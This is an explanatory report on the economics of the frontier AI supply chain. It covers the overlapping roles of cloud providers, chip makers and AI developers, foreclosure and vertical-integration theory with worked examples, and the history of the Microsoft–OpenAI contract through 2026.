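# AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers as partners, suppliers and competitors

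## Who supplies whom in frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains its own large general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers, rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, which run data centres and sell the use of them. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, buy many of their chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

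These suppliers also own shares in the developers, resell the developers' models, and train competing models of their own. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

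### The layers of the chain

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, divides the industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. In this scheme, each layer is an input to those above it. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs models, measured in chips, chip-hours or money.

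Nvidia designs its processors but has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, manufacturers then build the chips into server racks, data-centre operators install and power the racks, and cloud providers sell customers access to them.

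A developer uses this capacity for training and inference. A language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and the developer bears the cost before it has anything to sell. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but every question adds to the cost, and a popular service handles an enormous number of them.

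A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them private. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, under the terms of its licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access instead, often through an API (application programming interface). An API lets a customer's software send text to the model over the internet and get the output back. Customers usually pay by the length of the text they send and receive.

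API access, which Frost and colleagues do not count as a layer, matters for competition because cloud providers use it to sell other firms' models alongside their own. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft said that Foundry, its marketplace for models, offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-source ones, and that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on it.

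The top of the chain consists of finished applications, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot assistants, or a program that a hospital buys to draft letters.

### Following one question

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks a chatbot to summarise a claim. The insurer gets the chatbot by subscription from a software firm, which built it on Claude and buys access to Claude through its Amazon cloud account.

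The insurer pays the software firm, which pays for Claude through its Amazon cloud bill. Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, as Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus. That percentage overstates what Anthropic keeps. According to Futurum Group's analyst note *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the customer's full bill as revenue and records the cloud provider's portion as a sales and marketing cost. If the software firm's bill were $100 and Amazon kept $20 (an invented figure), Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of cost.

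Much of Anthropic's own spending on computing also goes to Amazon, because AWS is its main cloud provider and training partner, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. The contract includes a compute commitment, a promise to buy at least a stated amount of cloud services over a period. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

Amazon spends part of what it receives on electricity, buildings and chips. It designs some of the chips itself and buys others from Nvidia. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products. Hyperscale customers, which operate the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to the summary of Nvidia's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so about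 a quarter of its revenue covered the direct cost of its products, including payments to the firms that make the chips and their memory. The rest was left for research, overheads, tax and profit.

In this example, Amazon earns money from reselling Claude and from providing the computing. It also owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well. If the clerk had chosen Amazon's own model, Nova, Anthropic would have received nothing.

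Other products involve fewer companies. A ChatGPT subscriber who signs up on OpenAI's website pays OpenAI directly, though OpenAI still has to pay for compute. Google owns the Gemini app, the model, the cloud and the design of the chip. This is called vertical integration, and Google has taken it further than any other company in this market.

### Six firms and their roles

The table gives the position of six firms in late 2026.

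| Firm | Sells chips | Rents out compute | Trains models | Sells applications | Owns shares in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No; uses its own Maia chips in its data centres | Yes: Azure | Yes: MAI | Yes: Copilot | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Google | Rents out its own TPU chips | Yes: Google Cloud | Yes: Gemini | Yes: Gemini app | Anthropic |
| Amazon | Rents out its own Trainium chips | Yes: AWS | Yes: Nova | Yes: Alexa | Anthropic, OpenAI |
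| Nvidia | Yes, its main business | Runs DGX Cloud, where it also trains models with partners | Yes: Nemotron, open-weight | Mostly tools for building AI agents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| OpenAI | No | No; secures capacity for its own use | Yes: GPT | Yes: ChatGPT, Codex | None known |
| Anthropic | No | No; secures capacity for its own use | Yes: Claude | Yes: Claude app, Claude Code | None known |

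Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting shares. Nvidia and Microsoft joined a private sale of the same stock, with Nvidia committing $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2026), but the percentage may well be lower now because OpenAI has since agreed to sell a large amount of new stock. Microsoft still had the investment in the autumn of 2026, and Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports a net gain of $207 million on it for the quarter to September.

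Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI form fifteen pairs, and at least ten of those pairs are linked in more than one way. One firm may supply the other with chips or compute, resell its models, own shares in it, or compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each buy chips from Nvidia and design chips that can replace Nvidia's. Each also supplies Anthropic with compute, resells its models, owns part of it and competes with it. Microsoft has the same four links to OpenAI. Amazon has invested in OpenAI and sells competing models. Nvidia owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, its chips do much of their computing, and it publishes models that customers could use in place of theirs.

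The other five pairs are mainly rivals: OpenAI with Anthropic, OpenAI with Google, and the three cloud providers with one another. The cloud providers still have some common interest, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all own part of Anthropic.

### Why the roles came to overlap

Compute came to cost more than venture capital funds could provide. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the company's listing documents. Other counts differ because they include different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis) gives $895 billion for purchase commitments and leases combined, based on an amended filing. Nearly all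 of that is for compute, and about half is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was $17 billion.

Suppliers are among the few investors that can back promises on that scale. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion to come from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), lists the company's needs as "compute, distribution, and capital", all of which a cloud provider has. Earlier deals also combined investment with purchases of computing. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

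The cloud providers had their own reasons to agree. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud providers had invested a total of more than $20 billion. In return they received shares, compute commitments and, in some cases, a revenue share (a fixed percentage of a partner's sales) or exclusivity (a term that lets only one partner supply, host or sell something). One cloud provider argued in an internal document that waiting for its own models to mature would mean missing the chance to build know-how, and that a partnership would teach it faster how to refine such models. It was already planning its own models when it made the deal, so at least one of the three providers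 foresaw the later rivalry with its partner from the start.

Cloud providers also have a financial reason to design their own chips. Nvidia keeps three quarters of its revenue after production costs, and a provider with a workable chip can save part of that margin. The same reasoning applies to models. Microsoft expects its MAI models to approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release, at a fraction of the training cost, according to the summary of its autumn earnings call in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Nvidia, which started with chips, now develops models too. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) argues that Nvidia can afford to give its Nemotron models away because it earns the money back on hardware. The models complement the chips in the economic sense that they raise demand for them.

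Frost and colleagues used a language model to classify the business descriptions in the annual reports of large listed US firms. They found that the average firm was active in two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three to four in recent years. The method records whether a firm is present in a layer but not how much it sells there, so it doesn't measure market power. In the most recent period they covered, up to 2024, these firms accounted for nearly 70% of deals by AI producers in the market for models.

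Critics call part of this circular financing, because a supplier's investment can return to it as sales. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, the economist Baker (2026) says that a substantial portion of what Anthropic spends on computing from Amazon and Google comes directly or indirectly from those two companies. The indirect part comes from other investors, who gained confidence from the two companies' backing. Baker sees nothing wrong in principle with investing in a promising customer. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year before. In *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an analyst says that if spending on AI falters, Nvidia could lose chip sales while its shareholdings fall in value.

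Developers may already need less cash from their suppliers. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before the listing, and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its need for chips and data centres has not eased. Anthropic buys compute from several providers (multi-sourcing), but each of the three big clouds it uses sells a competing model.

None of this is clearly bad for the developers or the public. Frost and colleagues note that a firm active in several layers can lower its costs and invest more in innovation, and that the largest firms currently compete fiercely. They also cite research suggesting that tighter control of inputs could eventually keep new firms out. The concern in competition law is foreclosure, in which a supplier weakens a rival by refusing, degrading or overpricing an input the rival needs. A supplier that owns part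 of the rival and earns money from each of its sales has some reason not to do this. It remains unclear when that reason is strong enough to prevent foreclosure, and who bears the loss when it is not.

A cloud provider that hosts a developer's models can see things that other competitors cannot. The FTC's staff left open how cloud providers share this knowledge among their model-building, investment and cloud teams. An information barrier, which is a rule or technical control that keeps a partner's secrets from the staff who compete with it, would protect the developer. But the public would want some of what a supplier or rival might learn to be shared, such as a dangerous flaw in a model. How much of each kind of information passes between firms remains an open question.

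## When a supplier gains from competing with its customer

A cloud provider that trains its own model can earn money by selling compute to a rival developer, or it can withhold the compute and try to win the developer's users. Economists have studied the same choice among railways, breweries, cement makers and cable television companies. They call the supplier upstream and its customer downstream, and most of the theory concerns an upstream firm that owns, or could buy, a downstream one.

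### The single monopoly profit

In the 1950s and 1960s, many economists suspected that a monopolist would extend its monopoly into a customer's market by buying that customer. Chicago School scholars, including the lawyers Robert Bork and Richard Posner, replied that a chain of production yields only one monopoly profit, which the monopolist can already collect at its own stage.

Suppose, for example, that the number of units people buy is 100 minus the price, so they buy 40 units at a price of 60. Each unit needs one unit of an input, and production costs nothing. The largest possible profit is 2,500, from selling 50 units at 50 each. The only supplier of the input can charge 50 for it. If many retailers compete and have no other costs, they resell at 50. The supplier then earns the whole 2,500, so buying a retailer would not increase its profit.

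*Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) sets out the assumptions behind this result. The final product uses the input in fixed proportions, and no new supplier can enter. Either the retailers compete fully, or the supplier can charge each of them a fixed fee plus a price per unit and stop them reselling the input to one another. The supplier also makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Riordan finds such offers less plausible where a supplier negotiates individually with a few customers, which is how large AI developers buy compute.

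Where the assumptions hold, a monopolist has no reason to exclude its customers and may lose profit if it does. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) summarises the Chicago view that independent downstream firms can add to the monopolist's profit by offering variety or having lower costs.

Riordan describes a 1992 test of the theory by the economists Grimm, Winston and Evans, who studied railways that had a monopoly on one stretch of a route and faced competitors on the rest. If the theory were right, the monopolist could take its full profit on its own stretch, and competition on the rest of the route would not affect the companies shipping goods. But shippers did significantly better where there was more competition. One possible reason, Riordan suggests, is that regulators capped some rates on routes without competition, which may have kept the monopolist from taking its full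 profit there.

### Double mark-ups and direct sales

Chicago economists also pointed to a benefit of integration. If the small market above has one retailer instead of many, the retailer adds its own mark-up. The supplier's best price is still 50, but the retailer then sells only 25 units, at 75 each. The supplier earns 1,250 and the retailer 625. Together they make 625 less than a merged firm would. The economist Joseph Spengler described this problem, double marginalisation, in 1950. A merger removes one of the mark-ups, and the price falls from 75 to 50.

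A contract can do the same. The supplier could provide the input at cost and charge a fixed fee, and the retailer would then choose to sell at 50. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) allows such contracts, so removing double mark-ups is not a motive for merging in its model. A compute commitment has some of the same effect, because extra computing adds nothing to the developer's bill until the developer has used the amount it promised to buy.

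Double mark-ups also explain why a customer sometimes gains when its supplier starts to compete with it. Economists call it supplier encroachment when a supplier begins selling directly to its customers' customers. *The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment* (Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington, 2007) shows that a retailer can benefit even if direct sales bring no new kind of product and no cost savings. The supplier still earns a margin on everything the retailer buys, so it cuts its wholesale price to avoid losing too much of that business.

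The retailer gains only if selling directly is expensive for the supplier. Suppose the supplier in the market with one retailer charges only a price per unit and decides how much to sell directly after it sees the retailer's order. If direct selling costs it 57 per unit, its best wholesale price drops from 50 to 40.5. The retailer buys 38 units instead of 25, the supplier sells 2.5 units itself, and the retail price falls from 75 to 59.5. The retailer's profit rises from 625 to 722. If direct selling costs only 30 per unit, the supplier still cuts its wholesale price, to 45, but it sells 25 units directly and the retailer's profit drops to 200. In this market, the retailer gains from direct sales only if they cost the supplier between about 53 and 60 per unit. Above 60, the supplier sells nothing directly.

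A cloud provider is therefore less of a threat to a developer when its in-house model is expensive to run or unpopular with users, and it might even offer the developer better terms than a provider with no model would. As the provider's model improves, the developer's position gets worse.

Suppliers have other ways to limit the harm that their direct sales do to retailers. Arya and Mittendorf's *Competing with the Gloves On* gives the example of the toy maker Mattel, which promised shops that its online stores would account for less than 1% of its Barbie and Fisher-Price sales. Mattel also set higher prices online and kept some popular toys off the site. The paper advises a supplier not to respond when a retailer's advertising disparages its direct channel, since the supplier earns a margin on the sales the retailer wins.

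### Why a monopolist may want to exclude customers

Hart and Tirole found a gap in the Chicago argument. A monopolist may be unable to collect its single profit because its customers don't trust it to limit what it sells.

Suppose the small market has two retailers. The supplier offers each of them 25 units for a fee of 1,250, which would bring in the full 2,500. Once one retailer has signed, the supplier and the other retailer can do better by secretly trading 37.5 units. The price falls to 37.5, and the secret deal is worth about 1,406 to them. The first retailer paid 1,250 for its 25 units but takes in about 938 from them.

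Retailers who foresee this won't pay 1,250. Hart and Tirole show that each buys about 33 units, the price is about 33, and the supplier earns about 2,222. The problem gets worse with more retailers. With nine, the price is 10 and the supplier earns 900. This result depends on the offers being secret, and on a retailer not changing its beliefs about its rivals' offers when it receives an unexpected one. If it instead assumes that everyone gets the same offer, the supplier can still earn 2,500.

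A merger with one retailer removes the temptation. Every unit the merged firm sells to the other retailer lowers the price of its own units, so it prefers to sell 50 units itself and none to its rival. Rey and Tirole conclude that this foreclosure restores a monopoly power that the supplier would otherwise lose. An exclusive contract might achieve the same, but Hart and Tirole note that a customer may struggle to check what its supplier ships to others, and that courts have treated exclusive contracts harshly when they expect them to shut out rivals.

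By this argument, regulators who require a supplier to treat all customers alike can help it keep prices high. The supplier could charge each retailer a fee of 625 plus 25 per unit, and each would choose to buy 25 units. The supplier would again collect 2,500, because the rule prevents it from offering anyone a secret discount.

Rey and Tirole report a 2001 laboratory experiment by Martin and colleagues in which people played the supplier and the retailers under three sets of rules. Output and profit were close to the monopoly level when offers were public and when the supplier owned a retailer. As the theory predicts, secret offers often led to higher output and lower profit, but not always. Participants' beliefs about other players' offers also varied widely, which is a problem for a theory that relies on one particular belief.

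Few markets have a single supplier. If the rival retailer can buy a slightly worse or more expensive input elsewhere, the merged firm just loses the sale by refusing to supply it. Hart and Tirole find that the merged firm then offers the rival as much as the other supplier would, at a slightly lower price. A cloud provider that competes with several others would have a similar reason to keep serving a rival developer.

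In other versions of the model the two sides bargain over the gains from trade, and the motive for merging is to secure business:

- Where customers need less than suppliers can make, a supplier may merge with a customer to make sure of its orders. An investment that comes with a compute commitment does something similar.
- Where suppliers are short of capacity, a merged supplier directs its output to its own downstream business. The rival customer loses a source and may leave the market. The other supplier then has only one possible buyer and may stop investing as well. To prevent that, it may merge with the threatened customer, a response that Hart and Tirole call bandwagoning.

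Mergers can also help. A firm may be unwilling to build a plant for one partner if that partner can demand better terms once the money is spent. Common ownership removes this conflict. Because the same kinds of market allow both effects, Hart and Tirole offer no simple rule. They recommend extra scrutiny where the merging firms are large or efficient, and where those firms have traded a lot with outsiders.

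### Raising a rival's costs

A supplier can profit from weakening a rival without driving it out of the market. Steven Salop and David Scheffman developed this idea in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm that can raise a competitor's costs may gain at once, because the competitor then charges more or sells less. A firm that cuts its own prices to ruin a competitor loses money immediately and can only hope to recover it later.

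In 1990 Ordover, Saloner and Salop applied the idea to mergers between suppliers and customers. In their model, two suppliers sell the same input to two competing manufacturers, and competition keeps the input cheap. One supplier then merges with a manufacturer and stops selling to the other. The remaining supplier no longer has to compete for the independent manufacturer's business, so it raises its price. This increases the independent manufacturer's costs, and the merged firm gains sales or can charge more.

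The argument holds only if the merged firm keeps its promise not to sell to the rival. When the remaining supplier raises its price, the merged firm could profit by slightly undercutting it and selling to the rival. Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018) note in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* that Hart and Tirole, among others, made this objection. Ordover, Saloner and Salop published a reply, and other economists have since built models in which the problem does not arise.

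Levy and colleagues also list several studies that found cable companies favouring their own channels and excluding others. A study found that an oil refiner with its own petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. However, Rey and Tirole cite work arguing that US Steel's acquisition of a large amount of iron ore in 1905 and 1906 benefited the railways, which were major buyers of steel. Riordan later questioned that conclusion.

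### A condition for refusing to supply

These ideas lead to a simple test for one cloud provider and one developer. The provider earns a margin m on the compute behind each unit of the developer's sales. If it refuses to supply, it loses m on every unit. Other providers can take over part of the work, but a share s of the developer's sales cannot be served from elsewhere. Of those lost sales, a share d moves to the provider's in-house model. Each earns a margin M, after the cost of the compute that the model uses. Refusal pays if:

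s × d × M > m

The table uses invented figures, with m at 40 and M at 150.

| Share of sales with no other source (s) | Share of those moving to the in-house model (d) | Provider's stake in the developer | Gain from refusing | Loss from refusing | Refusal pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | None | 30 | 40 | No |
| 1 | 0.4 | None | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | None | 30 | 40 | No |
| 1 | 0.35 | None | 52.5 | 40 | Yes |
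| 1 | 0.35 | 25% | 52.5 | 55 | No |

If the developer has no other source of compute, refusing to supply it becomes profitable for the cloud provider once about 27% of the developer's sales would move to the provider's in-house model. If the developer can serve half its sales from other clouds, that threshold rises to about 53%. Having more than one source of compute therefore protects a developer even if it never switches provider.

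A capacity shortage makes refusal more attractive. Suppose other customers would rent any capacity the in-house model doesn't need, at a margin of 30. The provider then loses very little by turning the developer away, and if s is 1, refusal is profitable once d exceeds about 8%. A later section covers actual cases of refusal and rationing.

A provider can often earn more by raising its price than by refusing to supply. In the second row of the table, the provider makes 40 per unit by supplying and 60 by refusing. Suppose the developer earns 60 on each unit. If the provider raised its margin to 70, the developer would still earn 30, and both would be better off than under a refusal. This is possible because together they earn 100 per unit when the provider supplies the compute and 60 when it doesn't. With s at 1, refusal is better for the provider than any price the developer could afford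 only if d is above two thirds.

The Chicago argument has some force here, since the firms lose money by not trading. The provider is more likely to refuse to supply the developer if a long contract fixes the price, or if it misjudges what the developer can pay. Otherwise, higher prices or worse terms are more likely than a cut-off. Riordan explains that integration strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. While the talks continue, some of the customer's business moves to the supplier's own product, so the supplier loses less by waiting.

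In their 1996 book *Co-opetition*, Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff call another firm a complementor if customers value a company's product more when they also have that firm's product, and a competitor if they value it less. The same firm can be both. They judge how much a firm can demand by how much it adds to total earnings. In the example, total earnings are 100 with the developer in business and 60 without it, so the developer's added value is 40. It currently earns 60, which is why its supplier gains from threatening to leave. If the developer found customers that the in-house model could not win, its added value would rise and the threat would weaken.

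### The effect of owning part of the customer

A provider that owns shares in the developer loses investment income when the developer loses sales. If the provider has a 25% stake and the developer earns 60 per unit, the provider loses 15 for each unit the developer doesn't sell. This raises the cost of refusal from 40 to 55 if the developer has no other source, which changes the answer in the last two rows of the table. If some sales can continue on other clouds, the provider loses less on its stake because the developer still profits from those sales.

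Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, distinguish an owner's financial interest, meaning its share of the profits, from its control over decisions. The example assumes only a financial interest, but control can also change how the developer behaves. In Hunold and Schluetter's model, an owner's influence makes the part-owned firm take account of the owner's profits, as if it held shares in the owner. A developer influenced this way might compete less hard against its provider's AI model. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which limits this effect, although an investor that also supplies most of a company's compute may have influence without votes.

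A stake in one developer might also give a provider a reason to refuse to supply another. Suppose a provider with no model of its own owns 25% of developer A and refuses to supply developer B, which has no other source. If 40% of B's sales move to A, and A earns 150 on each, A gains 60 for every unit B loses. The provider's share of that is 15. If A also buys the extra compute from the same provider, that adds 16, for a total of 31. The provider gives up 40 on each unit B loses, so in this example it would lose money by refusing.

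Levy and colleagues analyse this asymmetry in general. A supplier that owns part of a customer bears the whole cost of refusing that customer's rivals, but shares the gain with the customer's other shareholders. The danger is greater when a downstream firm controls its supplier through a small stake, because the firm keeps all the gain from harming its rivals while the supplier's other shareholders bear most of the loss. In 2003 the media group News Corp gained effective control of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV with only 34% of Hughes Electronics. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so this danger does not currently arise with the three largest cloud providers.

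### What the condition leaves out

The calculation covers one decision about one customer, but other customers may see a refusal and take their business elsewhere. Rey and Tirole use this risk to explain why the US telephone company AT&T decided in 1995 to separate from its equipment business. The regional phone companies were major buyers of its equipment and were about to compete with it in telephone services. They could reasonably fear that AT&T would favour itself, and might have switched to other manufacturers. Under some conditions, a supplier earns more by giving up its downstream business than by keeping it and losing those orders.

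A refusal can also strengthen or weaken the provider's later bargaining position. A developer that survives will probably find other suppliers or build its own data centres. If it fails, the provider may face fewer competitors and be able to charge more for years, a gain that the condition does not count. The American Marketing Association's *How Do Retailers Change Their Strategy When Suppliers Like Sony Start Direct* (2024) gives some idea of how customers react when a supplier takes the milder step of opening a direct channel. Specialist shops found it harder than general retailers to drop an important brand, but they also saw a greater threat to their core business. A good relationship with the supplier mattered less than expected, reducing the chance of a break only if it was particularly strong. AI developers resemble the specialists, since they cannot do without compute and the provider's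 model competes with their main product.

Regulation can reduce what a supplier gains by refusing to serve a competitor. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of railways that owned a key bridge and the approaches to the terminal in St Louis and excluded their competitors. In 1984, after smaller airlines complained of high fees and poor placement on travel agents' screens, the US aviation regulator tried to impose equal access to the booking systems that large airlines owned. A provider that expects similar treatment may prefer less visible methods, such as slow service.

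Finally, the figures for d and M change as firms learn. A provider may get better at building or running models by working with a developer, in which case supplying the developer today makes refusal more profitable later. *Who Benefits from Supplier Encroachment in the Presence of Manufacturing Cost Learning?* examines a related problem in manufacturing. A supplier can learn to produce more cheaply by filling a retailer's large orders. That may lower the future wholesale price, but may also make it worthwhile for the supplier to sell directly. The retailer may therefore order less at the start than it otherwise would.

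### How Intel reassured its partners

*Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) examines how Intel, which makes computer processors, handled this fear when deciding whether to enter markets for products used with its processors. A new processor is worth more to buyers when other firms make software and equipment that take advantage of it. Nvidia similarly benefits when other firms develop AI models that use its chips.

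Intel believed that it lacked the skills to enter all these markets itself, so it needed many other firms to invest in them. Those firms had good reason to hesitate, because once they had invested, Intel could enter with a competing product or use its position to take most of their profit. A promise not to do so would do little to reassure them, since Intel might later gain by breaking it. Gawer and Henderson find that Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its commitment credible, while still entering some of the markets.

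According to Rey and Tirole, the phone maker Nokia also used its structure to reassure competitors. It wrote software that rival manufacturers used in their phones, and put that work in a separate division behind an information barrier. A single company's history cannot show how often such measures work, and Intel had an unusually strong reason to keep its partners investing. A cloud provider has less need to reassure a developer if the provider's own model can satisfy most of the same users.

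Google's Android phone system provides evidence from a larger group of firms. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps before and after Google entered the market for photography apps in 2015, and found that innovation by other developers increased substantially. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that the threat of Google's entry changed what Android developers worked on. Some may have moved into less profitable areas, but the shift may also have reduced duplicated effort. An AI developer that has promised to buy years of computing has much less freedom to change its plans than an app developer, who can change products at modest cost.

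## The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI has bought computing from Microsoft under a long-term contract since July 2019. The companies have rewritten the contract several times, but every version has included an investment, a purchase of cloud services and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into products such as Copilot, so each company supplies the other. Since 2023 OpenAI has shed most of the exclusive terms and promised to buy far more from Microsoft.

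The 36-page contract of 2019 became public in spring 2026 as a trial exhibit, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The plaintiff, Elon Musk, co-founded OpenAI and accuses it of abandoning its charitable mission with Microsoft's help, which both companies deny. Evidence about later versions of the contract comes mainly from the companies' announcements, which omit most prices and definitions, and from testimony and internal documents at the trial.

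Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that does most valuable work better than people.

| Term | July 2019 | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $10 billion more, with a limit on returns | No change announced | About 27% of the shares | Remains a major shareholder |
| OpenAI's compute | Azure only | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal | Azure is the primary cloud |
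| Sale of OpenAI's models | Microsoft is the preferred partner | Both companies sell; everything runs on Azure | API only on Azure | API still only on Azure, with an exception for US national security | Any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Licence | Some technology from before AGI | Exclusive commercial rights | Models and infrastructure, to 2030 | Models and products to 2032; research methods to 2030 at the latest | Models and products to 2032, non-exclusive |
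| Revenue share | None announced | None announced | Both companies pay | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030, under a cap |
| Compute commitment | None announced | None announced | "Large", with no figure | A further $250 billion | No change announced |

### Investment and equity

OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023, as Bass (2023) reported in *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) puts the total at about $13 billion.

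This money bought Microsoft a right to profits up to a set limit, rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI (2023) described itself as a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit, which would get whatever remained after everyone had reached their limit. Microsoft's limit, its "target redemption amount", was $92 billion, or about seven times what it invested, according to a January 2023 memo to its board described by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. From 2025 the limit would rise by 20% a year, plus inflation. Even without inflation, four increases would take it past $190 billion. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked on the size of the return, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that it could also have been zero or negative.

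David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, compared this with the nonprofit's terms. The limits for all participants totaled $275 billion. The nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, a fifteenth of Microsoft's, and Schizer asked whether Microsoft had contributed fifteen times as much. Relative to what each put in, though, the nonprofit did better, because its limit was 100 times the value the agreement gave its technology. The University of Michigan, which invested $20 million years before ChatGPT, also had a target of 100 times its money, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. The nonprofit was also due any profits beyond the limits. Schizer's stronger point was that the 20% increases would reduce those profits.

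In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and replaced the limited claims with shares. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. GeekWire describes this as a decrease from 32.5%, but that figure excludes OpenAI's latest funding rounds, which had diluted existing holdings. Microsoft exchanged a claim that would have grown by a fifth each year for shares whose value has no upper limit but can also fall. OpenAI could now offer other investors shares on normal terms.

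Microsoft's formal power over OpenAI remained small. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. At the trial, Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Redmondmag (2026).

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who left. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that the offer made the employees' threats to leave more credible and changed the board's calculations. Altman returned within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others, as Luciano-Adams reports, although the outgoing board formally appointed the new board. Microsoft could influence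 events that week without board votes because it could employ OpenAI's staff and run their work on its own computers.

### Where OpenAI buys compute

The 2019 agreement made Azure OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI got computers built for its research, and its needs as a customer would help Microsoft develop Azure. Microsoft (2019) announced that the two would jointly build new supercomputing technology. Fortune noted at the time that some of Microsoft's $1 billion investment might return to it as cloud purchases. By 2023 the exclusivity covered all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.

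In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a weaker right, a right of first refusal on new capacity, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another provider (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. In the same deal OpenAI made a large new Azure commitment.

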